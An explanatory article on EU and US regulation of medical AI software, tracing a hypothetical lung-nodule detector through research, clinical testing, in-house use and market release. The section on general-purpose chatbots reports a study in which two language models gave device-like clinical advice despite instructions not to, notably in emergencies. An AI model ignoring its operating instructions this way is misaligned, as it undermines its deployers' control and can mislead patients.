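# When a medical AI tool becomes a regulated product: development, clinical testing and incorporation into a medical device

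## How product law, research law and data law divide the life of a medical AI tool

A medical AI tool is software built around a trained model that helps clinicians detect, diagnose, predict or treat disease. The European Union, the United States and many other countries regulate such software under medical device law, which also covers CT scanners and infusion pumps. A medical device is a product, including software, that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Before selling a device, the maker usually has to show that it is safe and works as claimed.

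Much of a tool's life comes before that point. A research group can write code, train a model and measure its accuracy on old scans without asking a device regulator for permission. It may well need permission from someone else, because the scans show real patients and because somebody will eventually want to try the tool on new ones. The legal position depends more on what people are doing with the model than on how good it is. The same file of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can go from being a research project to being an unlawful medical product without any change to the code.

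A hypothetical university hospital wants software to find lung nodules, small spots on a chest CT scan that are mostly harmless but can be early cancers. It trains a detector on 40,000 past scans from its own archive. It then runs the detector on the scans of 3,000 new patients but hides the output from everyone treating them, which researchers call a silent trial. Next, it runs a live test on 500 patients, whose radiologists see the software's marks on the images. Satisfied with the results, the hospital makes the detector part of routine work in its radiology department. Finally, it licenses the model to a scanner manufacturer, which builds it into a machine that it sells to other hospitals. The model's legal status would change several times during this process, even if the model itself stayed the same from the silent trial onwards.

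### What device law attaches to

The main European statute is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). A separate regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on specimens such as blood and tissue. Article 1 of the MDR covers supplying a device on the EU market, putting it into service, and running clinical investigations with it. It does not list training a model. Supply counts even if it is free, and "putting into service" roughly means first use for the intended purpose, so a hospital can come under the MDR without selling anything.

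The other half of the test is intended purpose, which is the use that the maker states in the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the clinical evaluation. Software qualifies as a device when its maker specifically intends it for a medical purpose, while general-purpose software does not, even when it is used on a hospital ward. A spreadsheet of patient measurements is still general-purpose software, whereas a program that its maker presents as a detector of lung nodules has a medical purpose.

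American law has a similar structure but restricts a different act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Under the rules in its *Overview of Device Regulation*, a company whose device needs advance review may not "commercially distribute" it until the FDA has sent a letter allowing it, but the company can write the software without such a letter.

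The European Union has a second product law for AI, the AI Act of 2024, which legislators amended in July 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

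Developers who are free to build a tool still have reason to build it carefully. Under Article 10 of the European Union's MDR, a manufacturer that releases a device must ensure that it was designed and manufactured to meet the regulation's requirements, and must hold technical documentation that lets others check. These duties begin at release but cover work done earlier. If the hospital keeps no record of how it chose its 40,000 scans or who labelled the nodules in them, it may not break any device rule that year, but it will have difficulty later, when someone has to produce the technical documentation.

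### The three layers

Device law and the AI Act make up product law in the European Union, and they apply side by side. Both deal with whether a product that is supplied or used is safe and performs as its maker states. Research law and data law cover matters that product law does not.

Research law protects the people a tool is tested on. Part of it is in the MDR, which defines a clinical investigation as a systematic study in human subjects to assess a device's safety or performance. Such a study involves an ethics committee (an independent body that gives an opinion on the study) and rules on informed consent. A tool can therefore come under the MDR as an object of study long before it does so as a product. The definitions of market supply and putting into service explicitly exclude a device under investigation, so the live test on 500 patients would not by itself count as a release.

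The corresponding instrument in the United States is the investigational device exemption, which allows an unreleased device to be used in a clinical study. According to the FDA, a study of a device that poses significant risk needs approval from both the agency and an institutional review board, the US equivalent of an ethics committee. Studies of other devices need only the board's approval.

Some research duties are unrelated to devices. Under Recital 25 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), all research and development should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, including work to which the Act does not otherwise apply.

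Data law protects the people whom the records describe, and it applies from the first day. In the European Union, the main data law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives health data special protection. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule provides some of the same protection for records that hospitals hold. When the hospital copies 40,000 identifiable scans into a training set, it is processing personal data, whether or not a product results. It is also using the scans for a new purpose, since radiologists made them to treat patients. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member-state representatives, addressed this change of purpose in joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. MDCG (2025) is not binding, but it calls for data practices that comply fully with the GDPR and are open about why the data were first collected.

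The AI Act leaves the GDPR almost unchanged, but one narrow exception permits the processing of sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in an AI system. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widened that exception. The hospital might, for instance, want to know whether its detector misses more nodules in patients of one ethnic group. It could use ethnicity data for this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It could not share the ethnicity data with anyone else, and would have to delete them once it had corrected the bias or their retention period had ended, whichever came first.

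Permission under one of these layers is not permission under the others. An ethics committee's favourable opinion on the live test does not make the detector a lawful product, and if the hospital had no right to assemble the training set, lawful sale of the finished scanner would not fix that. In the example, data law applies at all five stages. Research law matters most in the live test and perhaps already in the silent trial. Product law starts to apply when the radiology department begins routine use, though with concessions for a hospital's own devices, and it applies in full once the scanner goes on sale.

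### Who is who

The heaviest duties fall on the party the law calls the "manufacturer" or "provider", which may not be the developer that built the model. Under the European Union's MDR, the manufacturer is the person or organisation that makes a device, or has someone else make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The AI Act defines "provider" similarly, and MDCG treats the two as the same party. A scanner company can therefore be the manufacturer of a nodule detector even if it wrote none of the code.

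A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, that uses an AI system under its own authority. The "user" in device law is instead the individual who operates the device, here the radiologist. The invented hospital is a developer during training and the sponsor of the live test, meaning the organisation that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the study. Once its own radiologists use the detector routinely, it is both provider and deployer, because under the AI Act putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

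Europe and the United States differ most in who checks the manufacturer's work. In the European Union, a notified body checks it for all but the lowest-risk devices. Belgium's medicines agency, FAMHP, describes notified bodies as private organisations that national authorities designate after checking their knowledge, experience, independence and resources. The authorities mostly monitor devices once they are on the market. In France, ANSM does this and also monitors the French notified bodies. No central European agency approves devices. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) supports the expert panels that notified bodies must consult on certain high-risk devices. In some cases, a notified body must also ask the EMA or a national authority for a scientific opinion.

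The FDA both reviews devices before release and supervises them afterwards. Private reviewers have a small role. The FDA has accredited 12 organisations to carry out the first review of 670 types of device, but the agency makes the final decision.

### Risk classes

How much checking a device needs depends on its risk class. The European classes run from I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to III. Manufacturers classify their own devices under the rules in Annex VIII of the MDR. DQS's *The MDR guide from the perspective of a Notified Body* lists intended purpose, invasiveness and potential harm among the factors. According to the notified bodies' association Team-NB, every device in Class IIa or above needs a notified body, as do sterile and measuring devices in Class I. For most other Class I devices, the manufacturer alone carries out the conformity assessment (the procedure that shows a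 product meets the legal requirements). Needing a notified body is also one of the conditions that make a medical AI system high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

In the United States, FDA regulations assign each general type of device to Class I, II or III. Most Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need no advance review. Most Class II devices need a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), and most Class III devices need premarket approval. The class numbers do not correspond to Europe's, so a company that knows its device's American class still has to work out the European one.

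### What a CE mark and an FDA clearance permit

The manufacturer, rather than a regulator, affixes the CE mark to a medical device. It first prepares the technical documentation and clinical evaluation, then completes the conformity assessment, with a notified body if the device's class requires one, and signs a declaration that the device conforms. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number follows the mark. Under the European Union's MDR, a device with the mark may move freely within the Union and enter service for its intended purpose.

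Those last words limit what the mark covers, so a mark on a nodule detector would not cover the same model in a program that predicts how long a cancer patient will live. Member states also keep their own rules on the organisation and financing of care, so no health service has to buy a marked tool. ANSM notes that the mark is valid for a limited period and that notified bodies reassess the manufacturer periodically.

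An FDA clearance is a public agency's decision that a device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the American market, called the predicate. The company must show this equivalence in a 510(k) submission, and it may distribute the device if the FDA agrees. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* contrasts this comparative standard with premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. A third route, De Novo classification, is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate.

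The obvious worry about clearance is that the comparison can only be as good as the older device. The agency responds that reviewers still examine safety and performance data, in submissions that now average more than 1,000 pages, and that it has ruled out 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, most of them since 2012. It adds that in any year fewer than 2% of cleared devices are recalled in the two more serious categories. The recall figure is less reassuring for software like the nodule detector, because a recall happens only after someone notices a fault, and a nodule that both the program and the radiologist missed may go unnoticed for years.

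Clearance and approval have different standards, so the terms are not interchangeable. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) points out that federal rules require this distinction between "cleared" and "approved" and also bar a company from presenting its FDA registration as approval of its products. The FDA warns consumers that sellers may use phrases such as "FDA registered" to mislead them.

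### The questions to ask, in order

The answers to six questions determine most of a tool's status under product and research law. Asking them in order saves work because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. Data law is not part of this sequence because it applies wherever there are identifiable patient records.

1. **Is it a medical device?** This turns on the purpose that the maker states. If the answer is no, device law drops out, although the AI Act may not.
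2. **Has anyone released it or put it into use?** While the hospital is only training on its archive, nobody has. Routine use in the radiology department changes the answer even though no money changes hands.
3. **Is anyone testing it on people?** In the live test on 500 patients, plainly yes. The silent trial on 3,000 is harder to place, because the software reads real patients' scans while nobody treating them sees what it found.
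4. **Who uses it?** A hospital that keeps its own tool to itself can escape many of the duties of a commercial manufacturer in the European Union, on conditions. Transfer to another legal entity ends that concession.
5. **Is it part of another product?** Inside a scanner, the detector may come under the scanner's assessment, and a different company may answer for it.
6. **Has it changed?** A retrained model, or the old model with a new purpose, may no longer be the device that somebody assessed, and the questions then start again from the top.

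## Deciding whether the tool is a medical device at all

Under both European and American law, the lung-nodule detector is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Regulators judge that intention mainly from what the maker tells other people about the product, including in its manual, screens and advertisements.

### The European definition

Article 2(1) of the MDR lists the purposes that make a product a medical device, including the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment of disease, and the investigation of a physiological or pathological process. Under Article 2(12), the manufacturer's statements about the product determine its intended purpose. These include statements in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's own assessment of the clinical evidence. The hospital's user manual for its detector therefore counts for much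 more than any unwritten view the hospital has of the detector's purpose.

MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025) stresses that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, plays no part in deciding whether software is a medical device. Staff-planning software falls outside the definition, although a rota error that leaves an intensive care unit short of nurses could hurt more people than a missed nodule. Software that detects nodules is a device even if a radiologist double-checks every mark it makes. It also does not matter whether the software runs on a phone, in the cloud or inside a scanner.

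MDCG breaks the decision into five steps, which the detector passes as follows.

1. The product has to be software, meaning a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data. The detector takes in CT scans and produces marks.
2. Software that merely drives or influences a hardware device, or serves as an accessory to one, leaves the sequence here, because the regulations already cover it as a part or accessory. A program that only moved the scanner's table would be an example. The detector does not control the scanner, so it goes on.
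3. The software has to do more with data than store, archive, transmit, losslessly compress or simply search them. A simple search matches a record's metadata, such as the date of a scan, against search terms. The detector analyses the image itself.
4. The software has to act for the benefit of individual patients. Programs that only aggregate population data, or that serve only epidemiological studies or registers, drop out. The detector's marks concern the patient on the screen.
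5. The software has to meet the definition of medical device software, which leads back to the purposes in Article 2(1). Finding possible cancers is part of diagnosis.

Since the last step returns to the definition, the sequence mostly rules out easy cases such as archives, email and billing. MDCG's examples are more useful for the hard ones. MDCG considers any computer-aided detection system a device if it provides information suggesting or excluding a medical condition, and gives automatic analysis of X-ray images as an example. Software that searches medical images for findings to support a diagnosis may also qualify, as may software that sharpens an image to help a clinician decide. Changing how an image looks for cosmetic reasons, or so that another program can open it, does not readily make software a device.

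A dashboard that tracks a laboratory's test volumes and turnaround times fails at the fourth step. It processes data, but its purpose is to help the laboratory run better rather than to help any particular patient.

The steps are the same as in MDCG's 2019 version of the guidance. The June 2025 revision, which Estonia's medicines agency has published in translation as *Juhised tarkvara kvalifitseerimiseks ja liigitamiseks* (2025), puts more weight on how manufacturers write the intended purpose. The statement must now describe every function that serves a medical purpose, and clinical evidence must support each medical claim. The revision also narrows the exception for simple search to exclude any search that contributes to a medical purpose, and MDCG gives searching by natural language processing as an example. A hospital therefore could not use the exception for its detector by calling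 it a search engine for scans.

### Two rulings of the Court of Justice

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of EU law. Two of its judgments set the limits of the definition of a medical device. Both concern the directive that preceded the MDR, but their reasoning still applies.

In *Brain Products*, case C-219/11, the Court held in 2012 that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. BioSemi sold a system called ActiveTwo that records electrical signals from the human body, including the brain. Its competitor Brain Products asked the German courts to stop the sales because the system did not carry a CE mark as a medical device. BioSemi answered that it did not intend the system for medical use. Brain Products had a respectable argument from the text, because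 the old directive listed the investigation of a physiological process among the uses that made something a device, without adding that the investigation had to be medical. But the Court reasoned that on this reading, sports equipment that measures how the body is working would need certification for no good reason.

Under the judgment, equipment such as a research tool does not become a medical device just because it could be used in a clinic, provided that its maker does not present it for that use. The MDR has since included this point in its definition of a medical device, which refers to "specific medical purposes" and then lists them.

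*Snitem*, case C-329/16, concerned software used in patients' care that had no physical contact with them. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, challenged the rule together with Philips France, which sold a program for intensive care and anaesthesia that already carried the CE mark. If the program was a medical device, France could not require a second certificate before allowing it onto the market, so the French government's case depended on such software not being a device.

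In 2017 the Court held that software is a medical device in respect of a function that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it does not act directly in or on the human body. The Court also accepted that one program can contain both regulated and unregulated modules, and that only the modules that meet the definition need the CE mark. Adding a nodule detector to a hospital's image archive therefore need not make the archive a device, although the detector is one. MDCG adds that the manufacturer must make the boundary between the modules clear to users and show that the combination is safe.

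### The American definition and its exception for decision support

The definition of a device in section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers instruments, machines and similar articles, including their components and accessories, that are intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or intended to affect the structure or a function of the body. This is close to the European definition, but in 2016 Congress added section 520(o), which excludes several kinds of software.

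The exception that matters most here is section 520(o)(1)(E), on clinical decision support, meaning software that helps someone make a decision about a patient's care. Software escapes the definition only if it meets all four conditions:

- Its maker does not intend it to take in or analyse medical images, the raw signals of in vitro diagnostic tests, or the signals and patterns that equipment such as a set of ECG leads records from the body.
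- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The detector fails the condition on images, and meeting the other conditions cannot make up for that. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) includes a closely matching example of a function that keeps software within the definition of a medical device, which is determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule.

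The FDA draws the line based on what the software takes in. It treats a radiologist's written report as medical information and the scan itself as an image. A program that uses the radiologist's findings to draft a summary, with a proposed diagnosis for the radiologist to revise, can therefore fall outside device requirements. If the program also reads the scan to produce the findings, it is regulated as a device. Similarly, the FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between the two.

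To help clinicians review recommendations independently, the FDA recommends that developers provide a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they relied on to develop it and how it performed in clinical studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the patients in those data resemble their own. The output should also flag missing or corrupted inputs. Software for urgent uses does not meet the independent review condition, however good the explanation, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to read it. Software for patients or their carers also falls outside the exception, which covers only advice to professionals.

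### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The agency's previous 2022 guidance on decision support was stricter about recommendations. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), only software that gave professionals a list of options could qualify for the exception. Critics objected that developers had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some also argued the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

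The FDA now accepts a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its example is software that suggests one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Another program may predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device that remains the focus of its oversight.

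The FDA has announced "enforcement discretion" for these single-answer programs, which means that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against them, but it has not declared them to be outside the definition of a device. Companies that rely on this policy run the risk that the agency will withdraw it. The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment on the first version, which they call unusual for changes of that size.

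European law has no equivalent exception. MDCG treats a tool as a medical device if it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, even if a doctor can check the reasoning. One of its examples is a program that ranks chemotherapy options for a clinician. The FDA accepts a prioritised list of treatments as a form of output, so a similar program could escape regulation in the United States if it met the other conditions. A legal opinion that a tool is not a device under American law therefore does not settle whether it is one in Europe.

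### How regulators prove purpose

Companies sometimes try to settle whether a product is a medical device by writing "not a medical device" on it. Wellness products provide the clearest evidence of how far this works, because their makers have the strongest commercial reason to sell something close to a medical device without having it classed as one.

American law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also has a policy of not examining whether other low-risk wellness products are devices. The agency's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version, extends that policy to some products that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose without piercing the skin. The maker must intend the figures only for wellness, and must have validated any that resemble clinical values.

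A product's labelling, advertising, user interface or functions can take it out of the policy, and a warning on a screen can be as strong evidence of medical purpose as a statement in a brochure. A product is excluded if it refers to a specific disease or diagnostic threshold, issues an alert that recommends a particular clinical action, gives guidance on treatment, or claims to be "medical grade". The app may suggest that a user see a health professional, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

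In July 2025 the FDA sent WHOOP, which makes a wearable fitness tracker, a warning letter about a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. According to the National Law Review, the FDA alleged that WHOOP was marketing the feature without the required clearance or approval, and cited the company's references to daily blood pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights. The agency also took the broader position that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. If that is correct, WHOOP could not have made the feature a wellness product by describing it differently.

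WHOOP disagreed publicly and kept the feature. It said the feature gave users a single daily estimate, as a range with a midpoint, and so differed from the monitors doctors use to diagnose and manage high blood pressure.

Six months later, the FDA's new wellness guidance gave the example of a wristband, very like WHOOP's product, that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure to help users assess their activity and recovery. The agency accepts it as a low-risk wellness product if the blood pressure values are validated and no claim implies medical use. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a blood pressure estimate is inherently diagnostic, and it brings the FDA much closer to WHOOP's position on that point. However, describing a product as "medical grade" still disqualifies it.

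A disclaimer can work when everything else about the product is consistent with it. The FDA accepts one for a wearable that measures lactate and other values in elite athletes, where the labelling limits the product to exercise and disclaims any diagnostic use. The agency also considers a glucose sensor that measures through tiny needles and carries a warning that people with diabetes should not use it. It accepts that the sensor's purpose is wellness, but the product still falls outside the policy because it pierces the skin.

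The European definition leads more directly to a similar result. Article 2(12) counts promotional materials and statements as well as the label, so a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence. If the hospital labelled its detector "for research use only" but demonstrated it to other radiology departments as a way to catch early cancers, the demonstration would also be evidence of its purpose. Leaving the purpose vague is no safer, since the UK regulator, the MHRA, treats a badly defined purpose as a potentially serious failure to meet device requirements in *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), partly because users may then lack the information they need to use the software safely.

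### General-purpose chatbots

The purpose test works least well for general-purpose products. A large language model can answer questions about chest pain or tax, and its developer may say nothing about medicine except that users should consult a doctor.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 clinical scenarios along with instructions based on the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device. They then judged whether the answers stayed within those criteria. Both models readily produced device-like output despite the instructions, notably in emergencies, where the FDA considers that nobody has time to review the reasoning. Both models are now old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often current ones would do the same. Whatever that rate is, a developer cannot assume that an instruction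 to avoid device-like advice will keep a model from giving it.

A chatbot that answers medical questions is not necessarily a medical device. Section 201(h) depends on intended use, and an output that the developer neither promotes nor designs for is weak evidence of intent. The rule is sensible because without it, any tool flexible enough to answer a medical question would need a medical regulator's permission to answer other questions too. But bad advice can harm a patient whether or not the developer intended a medical use. The more a developer knows about such use and builds features around it, the harder it is to claim that the use is unintended.

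The European Commission addressed the same problem under the AI Act in a draft of May 2026. The Commission took the view that a general-purpose system may be taken to cover high-risk uses if its provider describes it in broad terms. A provider could then no longer safely rely on leaving those uses unmentioned. The draft is not final, and it concerns the AI Act's high-risk category, not the MDR's definition of a device.

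The regulatory status of health chatbots also remains unsettled in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the technologies that have developed faster than the rules, and describes the FDA's 2026 update, which focuses on wearables, as only a partial solution.

### Two purposes for one detector

The hospital's detector is much easier to place, because its makers can describe exactly what it does. They could still describe it in two ways. Suppose that the first version of the project file reads:

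*The software sorts archived chest CT scans by whether they appear to contain nodules, so that researchers can select scans for studies. Nobody uses its output in the care of a patient.*

A later version reads:

*The software marks suspected lung nodules on chest CT scans of adult patients, to help radiologists find nodules that may need follow-up.*

The model, its weights and its accuracy can be identical under both statements. With the research statement, the software still does much more than a simple search, because it analyses the images, but it drops out of MDCG's sequence because it does not act for the benefit of individual patients. *Brain Products* supports the same answer, since a tool that investigates the body for research is not a device unless it has a medical purpose. In the United States, analysing a medical image rules out the decision-support exception, but the hospital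 does not need an exception if the software has no diagnostic use.

The detector is a device in both places because its purpose in the radiology statement is to find possible disease in a particular patient. The radiologist's presence does not change that. In the European Union, the statement's wording also determines the detector's risk class under Rule 11, which covers software.

The research statement is credible only if the hospital's conduct matches it. It would be hard to defend if the sorted list appeared on the radiologists' daily worklist with the suspicious scans at the top, or if the hospital's website credited the software with finding cancers early. If the hospital does start with research and later wants to help radiologists, it should openly replace the statement and assess the software again for its new purpose.

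The hospital also cannot honestly use the research statement indefinitely. By the time it runs the detector on 3,000 new patients, with the results hidden from clinicians, it is presumably testing whether radiologists could use it, and its study protocol will probably describe a tool for detecting nodules. The software then has a medical purpose, even though it has not yet influenced anyone's care. That alone does not mean that the hospital has released a device or needs a CE mark, because its duties under the MDR depend on what it does with the software next.

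## When duties begin in the European Union: development, placing on the market and putting into service

The heaviest duties on a medical AI tool in the European Union begin when someone releases it. Under both the MDR and the AI Act, this can happen in either of two ways: placing the tool on the market or putting it into service. The hospital could train its lung-nodule detector for years without doing either, but it would put the detector into service as soon as it switched it on for its own radiologists.

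### The definitions side by side

Both laws build on a broader term, "making available on the market", which covers every commercial supply of a product, not just the first. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the July 2026 amendment leaves the AI Act's definitions of all three terms unchanged.

| Term | MDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Article 2(27): any supply of a device for distribution, consumption or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Article 3(10): the supply of an AI system or general-purpose AI model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free |
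| Placing on the market | Article 2(28): the first making available of a device | Article 3(9): the first making available of an AI system or general-purpose AI model |
| Putting into service | Article 2(29): the stage at which the final user has a device that is ready for its first use on the EU market for its intended purpose | Article 3(11): supplying an AI system, either straight to a deployer or for own use, so that its first use for its intended purpose takes place in the EU |
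| Devices under clinical investigation | All three definitions leave them out | The definitions do not mention them |

A manufacturer places a scanner on the market when it sells the scanner to a distributor. If the distributor then sells the scanner to a hospital, that sale makes it available again but does not place it on the market a second time. The manufacturer must therefore finish the conformity assessment before the first sale, while the distributor mainly has to check that the scanner has the CE mark and the required documents.

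Putting into service concerns use. A scanner in the distributor's warehouse is already on the market, although no hospital has put it into service. The hospital's own detector can be put into service without ever being placed on the market.

The AI Act's definition of putting into service covers a hospital that makes an AI tool for itself, because it includes supply "for own use". The MDR's definition refers to a device being made available to a final user, which might suggest that somebody else has to supply it. However, Article 5(4) of the MDR treats devices that a health institution makes and uses itself as put into service. The hospital therefore puts its tool into service under both laws, though the MDR has concessions for in-house devices.

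Placing on the market requires a commercial activity under both laws, but the AI Act's definition of putting into service does not. If one public hospital gives its detector to another as a favour, the supply may not be commercial, yet the second hospital's first routine use can still bring the system under the Act.

The MDR makes its exception for devices under clinical investigation because manufacturers often need clinical evidence before release. The exception covers only use within the study. If a radiologist in the live test also uses the detector for a patient who is not enrolled, the software is not under investigation for that patient, even though it is the same copy on the same computer.

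### Each unit counts separately

The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook on product law in general, applies the term "placing on the market" to each individual product, not to a model or type. The conformity assessment may cover a whole design, but a manufacturer that sells 500 scanners of that design places 500 products on the market.

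The unit rule matters most when the law changes. Taylor Wessing explains that once new AI Act rules apply, further devices of an existing type must comply before the manufacturer supplies them. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) used the same rule to explain the transition to the Act's high-risk requirements. Legislators can relax the rule through transitional provisions, as they did in the MDR for devices certified under the older directives. The dates in both accounts have since changed, so neither is a reliable basis for planning a launch.

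For software, the rules most naturally apply to each copy separately. Suppose a company sells a nodule detector to one hospital in March and an identical copy to another in September, and a new requirement takes effect in June with no transitional relief. Only the September copy has to meet the requirement when it is supplied, and the product's launch in March does not exempt it.

The 2022 edition of the Blue Guide added a section on software. According to Cooley's (2022) summary, the manufacturer of a finished product should foresee the risks of the software inside it, including cyber risks that affect safety, when placing the product on the market. Combined with the unit rule, this means that a risk assessment made at launch can become outdated. If researchers discover in May that a certain kind of scan makes the detector fail, the company cannot reasonably rely on what it knew in March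 when it supplies the September copy.

Cloud software fits the rule less well, since the customer may never receive a copy. The cautious approach is to treat each new customer's access as a separate supply. If the law changed, the company would then have to update the whole service when the next new customer arrived, because all its customers use the same installation.

### The AI Act's two exclusions for research

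The AI Act has two exclusions that apply before a system is released or when it is not released at all. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) call them the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*.

The scientific-use exemption in Article 2(6) removes AI systems and models, along with their output, from the AI Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built them and put them into service. A finished system in daily use can still qualify. For example, a hospital that builds software only to sort archived scans for researchers can run it for years under this exemption, provided that nobody uses the results in a patient's care.

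The development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) covers any research, testing or development activity on a system or model before its release, even if the developer plans a commercial product from the start. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

| | Scientific use, Article 2(6) | Development phase, Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| What it exempts | Systems and models, with their output | Activities |
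| Does it allow routine use? | Yes, for research only | No |
| Does it allow a commercial aim? | Not if the aim goes beyond scientific research | Yes |
| When it ends | When the system gains another purpose | On release, or earlier for testing in real-world conditions |

Only the development-phase exemption can cover the hospital's detector for radiologists, because its makers want it to help patients. The AI Act does not apply to the hospital's work training the detector on the 40,000 archived scans and measuring its accuracy on others from the same archive.

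The word "sole" makes the scientific-use exemption narrow. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a company's lung cancer detector and uses it only for research. The exemption does not apply, because the company built the system for diagnosis. A university that built the same software for its own research would be exempt. The difference matters less to the university than it might seem, because the company has to comply with the Act anyway to sell the system.

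### Exempt activities and unreleased systems

Citing the development-phase exemption in Article 2(8), MDCG treats AI systems "not yet placed on the market or put into service" as outside the Act, whereas the article itself exempts research, testing and development activities. The two versions usually lead to the same result, but they differ in two cases.

The live test on 500 patients is one such case. The detector is still unreleased, so on MDCG's wording it would be outside the Act. But under the article, testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, so being unreleased does not settle whether the Act applies. MDCG recognises this, and adds that a clinical investigation of a high-risk device is real-world testing, which may go ahead under device law. Taylor Wessing had earlier found no exception in the Act for clinical investigations of devices that are high-risk because they need a notified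 body. It thought that companies would have to test them in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled scheme run by a public authority. MDCG's reading is more workable and hard to fault as policy, but its loosely worded sentence about unreleased systems is not a good reason for it.

The exemption for development does not remove the duty to comply if a regulated system later reaches the market or enters service, according to Recital 25 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Once the high-risk rules apply to the finished product, its provider must show that the training data were relevant and sufficiently representative, so the hospital needs its records from the exempt period for the AI Act as well as for the MDR. Someone who thinks of the detector as an "exempt system" could easily miss this.

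Until the Court of Justice decides between the two wordings, a developer is safer asking whether an activity is research, testing or development conducted outside real-world conditions than asking whether the system has been launched.

### Cases at the edge of release

Suppose first that the hospital posts the detector on its website as a free program, with an installer and a guide for radiologists. The hospital's duties depend on whether it supplies the program in the course of a commercial activity, regardless of price. The European Commission takes this to mean supply in a business-related context. It accepts that a non-profit organisation can supply products in such a context, and considers how regularly it does so, what kind of product it supplies and what it intends. A hospital that invites any radiology department to download its detector, answers support requests and issues new versions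 acts much like a software company. Article 6 of the MDR also requires a device to comply with the regulation if someone offers it online to a person or organisation in the European Union.

An open-source licence will not normally exempt a free program that helps to diagnose cancer from the AI Act. Article 2(12) excludes systems under free and open-source licences unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. A cancer diagnosis program will normally need a notified body under the MDR, which makes it high-risk.

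Researchers often post a model's weights alongside a journal article so that others can check the results. Weights alone are of little use to a radiologist, who needs other software to load a scan and display the marks. The AI Act regulates the release of AI systems and of general-purpose AI models, and a bare nodule-detection model is neither. Whether the MDR applies depends on the intended purpose, and a page that describes the weights as material for reproducing an experiment is evidence of a research purpose. The position changes if the researchers add a viewer and instructions for reading patients' scans. A company that downloads the weights and builds a clinical product around them will usually be the manufacturer and provider of that product.

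Meszaros and colleagues worry that non-profit projects that give disease-prediction models to public institutions may be subject to the whole AI Act, even though they have no commercial intent. They suggest that if such projects give up, commercial companies, mostly from outside the European Union, may take their place.

The MDR and the AI Act can apply to cloud software even when no copy of it enters the European Union. For example, a company in Boston could keep a nodule detector on its own servers while a hospital in Lyon uploads scans and receives the detector's marks. Article 6 of the MDR covers a device used commercially to provide a diagnostic service, online or by other means of communication, to a person or organisation in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act covers providers and deployers in other countries when their system's output is used in the Union.

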